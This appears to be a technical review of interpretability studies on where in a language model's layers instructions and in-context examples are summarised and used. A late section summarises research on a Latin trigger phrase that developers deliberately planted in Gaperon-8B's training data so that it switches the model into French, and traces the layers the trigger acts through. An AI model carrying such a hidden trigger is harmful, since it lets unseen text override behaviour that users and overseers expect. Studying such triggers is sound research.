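*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identifies function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compares them with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads are slightly deeper. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both functions. In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads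 appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

### Function vectors from written instructions

Todd and colleagues' method needs a version of the prompt that hides the task, but an instruction has no example answers to shuffle. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the instruction with random tokens about as probable as its own, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They measured each head's effect with all three replacements and averaged the results. A larger Llama model wrote the original instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", after seeing examples of about 50 tasks. Davidson and colleagues kept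 the five instructions that worked best for each task.

As with examples, they took the heads' outputs at the prompt's last token, which comes after the query. The vector therefore represents the task information the model had accumulated just before answering, which may not match anything it represented at the end of the instruction.

They summed the outputs of the top 20 heads and added the resulting vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the best models, this raised accuracy without an instruction from below 20% to above 50%. With the actual instruction in the prompt, the instruction-tuned versions of these two models averaged 83% and 85%, so the vector restores much but not all of the instruction's effect.

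The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained on instructions, gained much less. Layer 11 was apparently a poor choice for this model, since its instruction vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32 (47% of the way through the network). In the instruction-tuned models, the best layers were 11 of 28 (39%) and 14 of 32 (44%).

The models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. In the two Llama-3.2-3B models (base and instruction-tuned), only 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also in the top 20 for examples, and in the two 8B models only 4 were. The shared heads tended to be in later layers. On average, the top heads for examples had 2.2 to 4.8 times the effect of the top heads for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model uses more heads to read an instruction than to read examples. If so, 20 heads may capture less of an instruction than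 of a set of examples, which would help explain why instruction vectors restored less accuracy.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. Part of the benefit came from the size of the addition, since in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. The two vectors may also carry different information, and swapping the heads gave clearer evidence of this. A vector built from the example heads' outputs during an instruction prompt did worse than the normal instruction vector. Using the instruction heads' outputs during an example prompt lost accuracy too, but usually less. The instruction heads therefore seem to play some part in learning from examples, while the example heads do less for instructions.

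Davidson and colleagues say their results can't rule out that the method missed a representation that both kinds of prompt share.

### A digest at the end of the instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (February 2026), Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked at an earlier position. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released each stage of training: a base model, a version fine-tuned on sample responses, and a version trained further on preferences between responses. Each prompt gave an instruction and then a query. One pair of instructions asked for an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and another asked for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. The correct answer to the same query therefore depended on the instruction.

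The experimenters saved the residual stream at the instruction's final token, a full stop or a colon. The target prompt contained only a filler token followed by the query, and they replaced the filler's state with the saved one in one or more layers. The transplanted state could help with the answer only if it remained at the filler's position until later tokens attended to it.

The saved state can't depend on the query, because a position never attends to later ones. The experiment tests whether that state helps the model answer the query.

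The measure was the rise in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers, gained 0.05 on the flying question when the transplant covered layers 3 and 7 (19% and 44% of the depth). The preference-trained version gained 0.04. Neither layer on its own was among the ten best choices for the question, although that list went down to gains of 0.02 and 0.01. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity. The two layers together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects:

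f(layers 3 and 7) > f(layer 3) + f(layer 7)

The larger model had similar cases. In the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version, layers 0 and 13 gained 0.06 on the flying question, and layer 0 alone gained 0.02.

The effect is less clear in some cases. For antonyms, layer 3 alone gained 0.14 in the fine-tuned small model, the same as the best pair. For comparatives, layer 8 alone gained 0.12 in the fine-tuned larger model, and the best pair gained 0.13. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that superadditivity was statistically significant for all models and tasks, but their tests include single layers, where there is no pair to compare.

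The pairs of layers that do work may do so for a fairly simple reason. When the experimenters overwrite only layer 3, the filler's higher layers can't gather anything more from the instruction, which is no longer in the prompt. When they overwrite only layer 7, the lower layers still hold only the filler. Later tokens can read a position at every layer, and they may need the digest at several layers. If so, experiments that transplant a single layer will underestimate the digest's effect.

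The gains are small. Moving the right answer from twentieth place to tenth raises its reciprocal rank by 0.05, and the largest gain from any pair of layers was 0.17. On one counting task from BigBench, a collection of language-model tests, no pair raised it by more than 0.01. The final token holds usable information about some instructions, but these results don't support the stronger claim that it generally holds enough to do the task, at least in a form that one or two layers can pass on.

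A linear probe on the same token identified the task with over 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction. It also worked in the base models, so these states are distinguishable even without training on instructions. However, rewordings of an instruction share some vocabulary, which may have made the task easier to identify.

### From the digest to different attention heads

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then asked what the digest does. They traced paths through the 1-billion-parameter models from one token, up through the layers and across positions, to the answer. To keep the number of paths manageable, they followed each head only to the position it attended to most, and in later runs to its top two or three. They replaced the nonlinear steps with linear ones that match the model's behaviour for the current input. They counted a path if it alone put the right answer among the top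 100 tokens.

More of these paths usually started at the instruction's final token than at any other token. The flying instruction was an exception. Its first sentence was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", and its second specified a "yes" or "no" answer. Most paths started at the full stop of the first sentence, where the task was already fully stated. A model may therefore form a summary at the end of each part of an instruction, not only at the very end.

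Across different instructions, nearly the same heads were active on these paths in the lowest layers, but different heads were active in higher layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the digest determines which circuit, or set of connected components, later processes the query. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that a function vector has to be inserted early enough for later layers to act on it.

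But the tracing only observes the model. Different tasks lead to different answers, so the active heads in the upper layers might differ even if the digest didn't cause the difference. A more direct test would replace the digest with one from another instruction, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether the active heads change to match that instruction.

The study also says that base models form the digest, but that the digest can select circuits only after training on instructions. Its transplants give little support for this. On the flying question, transplanting with the best pair of layers produced a gain of 0.17 in the small base model, more than three times the gain in either instruction-trained version.

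### A task vector just before the answer

Li and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to study tasks defined by examples. Each example had a question line beginning with "Q:" and an answer line beginning with "A:". These labels, their colons and the line break between them are the same for every task, so they are good places to look for information the model has computed from the rest of the prompt.

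A linear probe identified which of 14 tasks the prompt contained at nearly every one of these format tokens after at least one full example. Accuracy stayed high even among nine list tasks that used the same words and so lacked the distinctive vocabulary of some other tasks. Probes trained on the other format tokens also identified the task at the colon before the answer, with 100% accuracy for tasks outside that group and 75% to 81% for the list tasks. The model therefore seems to represent a task's identity in much the same way throughout the prompt.

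Li and colleagues moved the state of each format token to the same token in a prompt without examples. The state of the colon just before the answer transferred most tasks, and it worked better the more examples the original prompt contained, up to 32. The states of the other format tokens produced almost no right answers for most tasks, although a probe could read the task from them. Most of the exceptions were probably tasks where the answer often begins with the first word of the question.

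Two tasks hardly transferred even from the last colon. The model had to count either the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, so the colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". All three models counted much better with 32 examples in the prompt, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps, which the model either doesn't compress into one state or can't restart from the transplanted state. Overwriting the last token may also have destroyed something that lower layers had already computed. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of the task.

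The same procedure gave broadly similar results on Qwen3 models. Translation into French and picking the first of five words were also hard to transfer. Function vectors, built from selected attention heads, also worked mostly at the last colon, but Li and colleagues could not get them to work in Gemma 3.

### When the answer has several parts

Li and colleagues also tested tasks with longer answers, which are a better test of persistence. In one, the model saw three words and had to give the antonym of the first, the capital of the second and the French for the third, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". Transplanting a vector from the last colon was usually enough to produce "lower" but not the rest. The transplanted state was still in the cache when the model came to write "Athens", so having it there was not enough for the model to complete the whole task.

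The missing parts were at the commas. Li and colleagues copied the state at a comma in a prompt with eight examples to the matching comma in an answer without examples. The next word was then right between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the state from the colon instead, the next word was right less than 0.5% of the time. The comma's state didn't help with later words, which were right less than 2% of the time.

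The model thus seems to prepare each part of the answer shortly before writing it. In a normal prompt, when the model processes a comma in the answer, it can attend to the examples and retrieve the information for the next part. After a transplant, there are no examples to attend to. The results don't show whether the model normally retrieves this information from the example words themselves or from states that summarise them.

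A single transplant did work for some longer tasks, including some that repeated one operation or rearranged a list. When producing later tokens, the model may have read the task from the transplanted colon, which stays in the cache. It may also have inferred the task from the words it had already written, since one antonym is a good hint that the next word should be an antonym too. Even in the mixed tasks, the colon may hold some information about the later parts. Its state for "antonym, then capital, then French" differed from its state for antonyms alone, although the different words in the prompts may account for some of this.

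### Eager or just-in-time?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction processing as eager, meaning that the model forms a digest before it reads the query. They contrast this with just-in-time processing, where the model works on the instruction only while or after it reads the query. Li and colleagues call their own finding just-in-time. The two studies seem to contradict each other, but their experiments differ in almost every respect. Davidson and colleagues' study shares features with both, so it is a useful comparison.

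| | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt sets the task by | Instruction | Examples | Instruction |
| Source of the vector | End of the instruction, before the query | Mainly the token before the answer | Token before the answer |
| Destination | Filler token before the query | Same token in a prompt without examples | Last token of the prompt |
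| Intervention | Overwrites one or more layers | Overwrites one layer | Adds the summed output of 20 heads |
| Measure | Rise in reciprocal rank | Exact answers | Accuracy |
| Main result | Gains of up to 0.17 for pairs of layers | Transfers most simple tasks | Above 50% in the best models |

The difference in measures alone could explain much of the apparent disagreement. If a transplant moves the right answer from twentieth place to tenth, reciprocal rank rises by 0.05 but the number of exact answers doesn't change. A study using reciprocal rank would then detect a weak summary of the task before the query that a study counting exact answers would miss.

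In Li and colleagues' prompts, the colon after the last "Q", which comes after all the examples and before the query, is roughly comparable to the end of an instruction. Moving its state to the same colon in a prompt without examples did almost nothing to restore the task. Moving it to the colon before the answer partly restored the task, to a degree that varied with the task and the model. So the model had already worked out something usable from the examples before it saw the query, but the last token seems to have had no way to read it from the colon after "Q".

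Written instructions also leave a strong task vector at the last token, after the query. Davidson and colleagues extracted one from OLMo-2 7B, the larger of the two models that Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested, and it worked better there than in the older Llama 2. An instruction-tuned OLMo-2 therefore has a usable summary of the task at the end of the instruction and a more effective representation just before the answer. These could be two stages of one process, in which the model summarises the instruction early and then combines that summary with the query at the last token.

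On this reading, the two studies don't conflict. There is good evidence that the model forms a digest of the instruction early, but it may still process the instruction further once the query arrives. The model may also have processed the task before the last token, even though only a vector taken from that token transfers it, since the task was identifiable long before then.

It is still unclear whether the late vector depends on the early digest. The last token might read the digest at the full stop, the instruction's own words, or both. An experimenter could test this by using one model and one set of instructions, blocking the last token's attention to the full stop, and measuring how much of the late vector remains. None of the three studies ran this test.

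### Whether the model needs the vector

A successful transplant shows that a state is enough to make the model perform a task when nothing else in the prompt specifies that task. In normal use, the instruction or examples are still in the context, so the model may be getting the task from them without using that state.

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models need the function-vector heads by disabling them. They replaced each head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information about the current task but keeps the output in its usual range. They chose the heads using 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled function-vector heads than when they disabled induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Some heads belong to both groups, so they repeated the test with those heads excluded.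 In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

This is good evidence that models rely on these heads when they learn a task from examples. The same may not be true of instructions, which models process mostly with other heads and in a more distributed way.

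Even for prompts with examples, the evidence concerns the heads rather than the exact vector. A function vector adds up average outputs from heads in different layers and inserts the total at a single layer, which never happens in a normal run. Experimenters also often pick the layer that works best. A strong result under these conditions shows what the upper layers can respond to, which may include vectors the model would not have produced itself.

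Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models and added them to the base versions of those models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly as high as in the tuned ones, although the base models' own instruction vectors worked less well. The two Llama-3.2 base models gained little or got slightly worse. Where the transfer worked, the base model could apparently already act on a good task vector before instruction tuning. The tuning seems to have improved how the model builds that vector from the text.

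A vector from the last token also doesn't show how the task got there, for the same reason that a probe at that position can't. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' transplant is more specific, because it shows that later tokens can read a task from the end of an instruction. But the target prompt contained no other source for the task. When the full instruction is present, the model could still read the task mostly from the words themselves.

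## Blocking: the layer after which the model no longer needs to see the instruction

Blocking directly tests how much a model relies on the instruction's own tokens. The experimenter leaves the instruction in the prompt but stops later tokens from attending to it, usually from some layer upward. If the output stays the same, the later tokens had already received the necessary information from the instruction at lower layers.

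In many models, the layer after which the instruction can be blocked is around the middle of the network. Each new token still goes through the lower layers, where it can read the instruction again, so this result doesn't show that the model reads the instruction once and then stores it.

### How the mask works

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) introduced the version of this test that starts at a chosen layer. The mask adds a term to the attention score that position i gives to position j:

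score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + m(j)

In layer ℓ and every layer above it, m(j) is −∞ if position j belongs to the masked text. Otherwise it is 0. Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero. The experimenter repeats the run for each ℓ from 1 to the top layer and plots performance against ℓ.

After masking, the weights of the remaining positions still have to add up to 1. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, masking the first raises the other two to 0.5 each, so the head passes on content that it had given little weight. A drop in performance may therefore come partly from this reweighting.

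*VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, masks attention at all layers, at a single layer, or in a window of neighbouring layers. It includes the window because information can easily bypass a single-layer block through the residual stream, which still carries whatever lower layers have added.

### Translation from examples

Sia and colleagues tested translation between English and French. Their prompts contained five example sentences with translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. Some prompts began with an instruction such as "Translate from English to French". The sentences were labelled only "Q:" and "A:", so the labels didn't reveal the task. The mask hid either the examples alone or both the examples and the instruction from every later position, including the tokens the model generated for the translation.

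BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by how closely a translation matches a human one. The score was close to zero when the mask started at the lowest layers. It rose steeply as the mask started higher, then levelled off well before the top layer. Masking the examples only from that point upward made little or no difference.

The first version of the study used models that are now old. The published version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, added Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the approximate layer at which each model's performance levelled off.

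| Model | Direction | Plateau begins | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 32 layers | French to English | 14 | 44% |
| LLaMA 7B | English to French | 18 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | French to English | 13 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | 16 | 50% |
| BLOOM 3B, 30 layers | Both | 15–20 | 50–67% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, 32 layers | Both | 25 | 78% |

Sia and colleagues report a range of layers 13 to 15 for the LLaMA models. The plateau came earlier for translation into English, the main language of most of these models' training data. Instruction tuning did not noticeably shift the plateau, and in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, neither did the number of examples.

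Just below the plateau, starting the mask one layer higher could raise the score by more than 20 BLEU points. In Llama 3.1 8B, performance rose from near zero to near its maximum within a few layers. Sia and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, the context has not yet affected the task. In the second, the model is identifying the task, and in the third, it has recognised the task and no longer needs the context.

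The upper half of the model still uses the sentence it is translating after it has stopped needing the examples, so the plateau doesn't mean that the model no longer needs any earlier text at that depth. Sia and colleagues tested this by masking the whole input, including the sentence to be translated, and leaving only the translation written so far. The models then needed attention to the input up to much higher layers, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA 7B never got back to their normal quality, however late the mask started. When they masked only the sentence to be translated in Llama 3.1 8B, quality rose slowly as the mask started later, and often levelled off just a few layers from the top.

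How far this carries over to written instructions depends on the model. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored near zero when given an instruction with no examples, so their plateaus are evidence only about examples. The model also has to do the task well for a plateau to appear. When writing Python programs, StarCoder2, a model built for code, plateaued at layer 19 in its 3-billion-parameter version and at layers 20 to 23 in its 7-billion-parameter version. Llama 2 wrote code poorly, and its scores improved only gradually as the mask moved up the layers.

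### What the computing saving assumes

If no later token needs the examples above layer r, the program doesn't have to process them there at all. Sia and colleagues estimate the saving for a model with n layers and k examples as

(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

The first factor is the share of layers that can skip the examples, and the second is the share of the prompt that the examples take up, assuming each example is about as long as the new sentence. For LLaMA 7B with r = 14 and five examples, this gives 18/32 × 5/6, or 47%, which the paper rounds down to about 45%. With the Llama 3.1 plateaus, the result would be 49% for translation into English and 42% for translation into French.

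In the other 14 layers, the keys and values for the examples have to stay in the cache until the translation is finished, because each new token attends to them there. For a 20-token instruction in Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the keys and values above layer 16 would leave half of their 2.6 MB in the cache, and the experiment gives no reason to think the model could do without that half.

### Two-step tasks and written constraints

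Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, used the same mask to test whether a model learns the parts of a task at different depths. They wrote 15 tasks with two steps each. In one, the model gives a word's antonym, capitalized, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contained five examples of the whole task and never showed the intermediate answer, "slow".

When the mask started within a certain range of layers, it led the model to give an intermediate answer, the uncapitalised antonym. As the starting layer moved up, that answer became rarer and the capitalised one more common, so the two curves crossed in an X shape. The pattern appeared in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Apparently the models learned from the examples to give an antonym at an earlier layer than they learned to capitalise it. If they had learned the whole task at once, their answers should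 have changed directly from useless to correct.

The order may arise partly because lower case is the normal way to write "slow", so the examples have to override that default as well as specify a step. Yang and colleagues also point out that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, and that the method may separate similar steps less well.

Their other test, which is closer to ordinary use, used 69 prompts from TRACE, a collection of complex instructions. Each prompt has a task description, such as "Can you introduce Beijing to me?", and a list of constraints, such as answering in JSON, a structured data format. They masked only the constraints, and another model scored how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met each one, from 0 to 10. Scores for output format rose sharply as the mask's starting layer moved from 17 to 20 of 28 (61% to 71% of the depth). Scores for tone and style, and for content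 the answer had to include, rose more gradually.

The model needed these written instructions through deeper layers than the Llama models needed their translation examples. The comparison is loose, since the model, task and scoring all differ, but it suggests that a model doesn't finish reading all its instructions at a single layer. A rule about format and a rule about tone in the same prompt can stop being needed at different layers.

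### Swapping the keyword

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, by Pola and Balasubramanian, replaces the instruction's states instead of masking them. In one of its tasks, the prompt lists two facts, "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron", and asks for the value of the field named by a keyword. If the keyword is "fruit", the answer is "mango". A second prompt changes only the keyword, to "metal", so the answer becomes "iron".

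The experimenters patch the state of "metal" into the position of "fruit" at a single layer. The answer changes from "mango" to "iron" if later tokens still have to read the keyword above that layer, but stays "mango" if they have already read "fruit".

The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changes to that of the other prompt:

flip rate at layer ℓ = (1/N) Σ 1[answer after the swap at layer ℓ = answer to the other prompt]

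The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. If 45 of 50 answers change, the flip rate is 0.9.

They locate the drop by fitting a step to the curve. They try every break that leaves at least two layers on each side, and keep the one with the smallest total squared error between the flip rates and the average on their side. For example, if a six-layer model had flip rates of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a break after layer 3 would give averages of 0.97 and 0.1 and a total squared error of 0.03. Breaks after layers 2 and 4 would give errors of 0.50 and 0.45, so the onset would be layer 3.

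Pola and Balasubramanian tested instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this task and two others: finding who wanted to go to a certain place, and giving the first or last letter of a word. In every case the flip rate was high from the lowest layers up to the onset and then fell towards zero. The onset layer varied with the task and the model. Fitting a step always produces a break, even in a curve that declines steadily, so the evidence for a sharp change comes from the shape of the curves, not the fit.

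They also joined pairs of tasks. In one case the prompt lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel" and asks for the first letter of the selected value, so changing the keyword from "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c". The extra step didn't systematically move the onset in either direction. This makes sense because the keyword only selects a field, so the model can read it at the same depth and do the extra step afterwards. The result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who masked the examples that specified both steps.

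One control, meant to rule out effects of position, is weaker than it looks. Swapping the states of words in the list of facts changed no answers at any layer. But the facts come before the keyword, so their states are identical in both prompts and swapping them changes nothing.

#### Copies at other positions

Pola and Balasubramanian's conclusion that the layers above the onset don't re-read the keyword is fair, at least for these tasks. But those layers may still read other parts of the instruction, because the tokens after the keyword, including "Final answer only: one word.", could carry its information. Suppose the full stop in that line copies "fruit" at layer 10 and the last token reads it from there at layer 18. Swapping the keyword at layer 14 would leave the answer as "mango", even though the model would still be reading the instruction above that layer. Below layer 10, the same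 swap would change the answer, because the full stop would then copy "metal".

The onset is the layer by which the keyword's content has moved to other positions. Swapping only the keyword can't show which ones. The instruction's closing token is a realistic possibility, because *Patches of Nonlinearity* traced more of the influential paths to that token than to any other.

Pola and Balasubramanian also tested whether the instruction moves to the prompt's final token by swapping that token's state in the 8-billion-parameter model. The swap had almost no effect below the onset and a growing effect above it, so the instruction reaches that token in later layers. The flip rate never became as high as it had been for the keyword, which they interpret as a sign of a weaker, more compressed signal.

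There may be a simpler reason. The last token's state after the top layer completely determines the next word, so swapping it there should change nearly every answer. If it didn't, the swapped token probably came slightly before the last one. Instruction-tuned Llama models normally get a few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer.

### After the request has formed, the model still looks back

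Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran a similar swap at the last token, with clearer results. Take a story set in Valencia followed by a question about the city, and a story about Bob in Paris followed by a question about the main character's name. The experimenters save the last token's state from the Valencia prompt and insert it at the same layer in the Bob prompt. There are three possible outcomes:

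- In the lower layers, the answer is "Bob", because higher layers gather the original question again.
- In the upper layers, the answer is "Valencia", because the saved state already contains it.
- In between, the answer is "Paris", the right answer to the Valencia prompt's question about Bob's story.

Neither prompt asks for "Paris", so the saved state must have contained the request for a city but not yet the city's name, and the layers above used that request to search a different story. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the swap worked best at layers 15 and 16. Swaps below layer 13 did not change the original answer, and swaps above layer 27 produced the other prompt's answer.

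Variengien and Winsor repeated the test on 15 sets of retrieval tasks and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 pairings in which the model reliably solved the task. In 98 of these, the recombined answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. On the story questions, the swap worked between 40% and 80% of the way through the model's layers. It also worked when one prompt put its question before the story and the other put it after, so the state represents the question's meaning and not just its position.

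The upper layers seem to act on this state even when the text contains competing instructions. Variengien and Winsor added text to the stories that led Pythia-12B to name the wrong city, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Inserting the last token's state from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The same state could be used for every question because they all asked for the city.

These results explain why masking the examples and masking the sentence to be translated have such different effects. Once the request has formed at the last token, the model needs the question less, but it still has to find the answer in the story. Similarly, a translating model can stop attending to the instruction in its middle layers but continue attending to the source sentence in later layers.

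The effect appeared quite suddenly between layers 14 and 15 of Pythia-2.8B. Variengien and Winsor think the request comes from the question's own positions, where the model does much of the interpretation, and that attention then copies the result, which would be a digest, to the last token.

### Corrupting everything before the current token

Other experiments disturb all of the earlier text at once. Besides swapping "Italy" for "France", Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tried three cruder changes to 32-layer models:

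- Noise: they replaced the states of all earlier tokens at layer k with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each state.
- Freezing: they kept the earlier tokens' states from layer k and reused them in all higher layers.
- Skipping attention: they removed the attention step from layer k upward, leaving only the MLPs.

Freezing keeps the information from the earlier tokens available but stops further processing of it, whereas noise destroys it. The table shows the layer from which each change left performance about normal. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages.

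| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, three models | About 15 | About 20–25 | About 20–25 |
| Simple sums, Llemma 7B | 16 | Top 10% of layers | Accuracy stays at chance |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi 6B | 25 | Never fully | Never fully |
| SQuAD, Mistral 7B | 30 | Never fully | Never fully |

On capital cities, freezing the earlier tokens' states is harmless from about layer 15, but noise in those states does damage until layer 20 or later. Between those layers the current token must still be reading from the earlier tokens, though the earlier tokens need no further processing. The table suggests that this stretch falls between the two phases Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe, in which the model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally.

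The exceptions are large. On SQuAD, Mistral needed to process the passage normally almost to the top of the network, while Llama 2, which has the same number of layers, did not. When the models summarised news articles, noise in the top layers substantially lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral but not those of Yi. A cutoff at half or two-thirds of the depth is common but not a general property of transformers.

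Arithmetic is more puzzling. The sums had two or three single-digit terms, such as "1+2+3=". Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to attend to every term through all the layers. Yet noise in the top 10% of the layers did little harm, so the contents of the earlier tokens can't have mattered much there. Unlike noise, skipping attention also stops the current token from attending to itself, and the model may need that self-attention. The noise result is therefore better evidence of where the model reads earlier tokens, and it still puts the cut-off much higher for arithmetic than for capital cities.

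#### Skipping a layer and erasing a state

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time at earlier tokens in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. These later layers were as important as any others for predicting the word after the current token.

Skipping a layer removes only what that layer would have added. Later tokens can still read what lower layers wrote to the stream, so this test is more like freezing than masking. A test closer to masking replaced one token's whole state at a given layer with an average over many texts. On a simple arithmetic problem, every token's state mattered until about the middle of the network but mattered little after that. The results were less clear-cut on a question with two steps of reasoning, but the second half of the network still seemed to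 contribute nothing that later tokens used.

The cut-off was no deeper for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems of different difficulty, and questions with different numbers of reasoning steps, and found that much the same layers influenced later tokens. This agrees with the stable onset in Pola and Balasubramanian's two-step tasks.

If later tokens make little use of what the upper half of the network writes at earlier positions, a relay in a 32-layer model can make only about 16 hops instead of 32.

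Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, departs from this pattern. Its lower layers seem to process each token largely independently, and it starts combining information across positions only at around layer 40. A single layer appears to move most of that information. The top layers still have little effect on later tokens, but blocking access to the prompt from the halfway point would cut this model off just before it reads it.

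### A planted phrase that switches the language

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a three-word Latin phrase that works like a hidden instruction to write in French. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, had deliberately included the phrase in the training data. When an English text ends with this phrase, which takes up nine tokens, the model continues in French. The study's score is the average logit (the raw value the model assigns to a word) of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, so it is positive when the model favours French.

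Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the phrase's keys and values in the cache, one layer at a time, and found that only layer 0 (the lowest) and layer 17 were critical. When they then started from layer 0 and added higher layers to the block, the model stayed in English throughout, so losing the bottom layer alone was enough to stop the switch. When they started from the top and added lower layers, the block had no effect at first, and then the preference for French declined gradually until layer 17. The last token had collected the necessary information by that depth, which is 53% of the way up and close to the plateaus for translation.

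Zeroing the cache at layer 0 presumably also stops the tokens of each Latin word from attending to one another, so the model can't combine them into words. This may be why layer 0 matters, and it has little to do with the last token. Each word consists of three tokens, and the phrase's effect depends on their order. The model preferred French in 98% of prompts with the intact phrase, but in 12% with all nine tokens scrambled. Reordering whole words made little difference in most cases.

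In another of their experiments, they corrupted the phrase and restored the correct state at only the last token. Most of the recovery then happened in a different range of layers, between 3 and 7. Many attention heads contribute there, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Blocking any one of those layers does little because the others compensate. *VLA-Trace* describes this weakness of single-layer blocks. The model therefore reads the phrase at other layers besides the two critical ones, which are the ones it can't compensate for losing.

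The role of layer 17 is less certain, because removing its entire attention output didn't reliably stop the switch. Zeroing a key also differs from masking it, since a zeroed key has a score of 0 rather than −∞. It can still take weight away from other positions, which may cause some of the damage.

Using a probe instead can be misleading. In the same study, probes trained to tell French from English classified the text as English at layers 17 to 26, although corrupting the last token's state at any of those layers stopped the switch.

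### An instruction that the upper layers do need

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that seems to contradict all of this. They gave models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and a text that supported different answers, followed by an instruction naming which one to use. In the deep layers, blocking attention from the answer to the instruction made the models much worse at using the right source, while blocking attention from the answer to the image or text had a negligible effect.

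The order of the prompt explains the difference. In the prompts with an image and text, the instruction comes last, so its positions can attend to both. In the deep layers, a readout of those positions agreed with the model's final answer in over 95% of cases, so the answer token is reading a decision the model has already made there. In the translation prompts, the instruction comes first, so its positions can't contain anything about the sentence to be translated, and the model has to apply the instruction to the sentence at later positions.

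The layer after which a model no longer needs to see an instruction therefore depends on where the instruction appears in the context. A system prompt at the start of a conversation resembles the translation prompts, while a request at the end of a long document resembles the prompts Zhang and colleagues used.

### What the cut-off says about persistence

All of these cut-offs are measured in layers. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B translates a passage into French, with the examples masked from layer 16 upward. Each new token first passes through layers 1 to 15, where the model can still attend to the examples and infer again that the task is translation. Over a 500-token translation, it can do this 500 times.

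The plateau also does not favour re-reading over the alternatives. The source sentence's states may have absorbed the task in the lower layers while the model was processing the prompt, and the new tokens may read it from there (a relay). Or the new tokens may read a digest in the last example. In all three cases, the new token has the task by layer 16, so masking the examples above that layer changes nothing.

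The single-word tests provide even less evidence about what happens over time, because Pola and Balasubramanian, and Variengien and Winsor, measure only the first token of the answer. The request that forms at the last token of the prompt, halfway up the network, is used for that one word. To write a second word, the model has to form the request again at a new position or attend to the old one.

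Testing persistence requires a mask that starts at a certain token and covers every layer. The two kinds of mask answer different questions:

| The mask covers | For which tokens | If the output doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer ℓ and above | All later tokens | The model needs nothing from the instruction's positions above layer ℓ |
| Every layer | Only those after a chosen token | By that token, the instruction's content is available somewhere else |

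In the translation experiment, this would mean letting the source sentence's tokens attend to the examples normally and blocking only the translation's tokens from attending to them, at all layers. Good translations would show that the states of the source sentence, or of the delimiters around it, encode the task. Sia and colleagues always masked the examples from both the source sentence and the translation.

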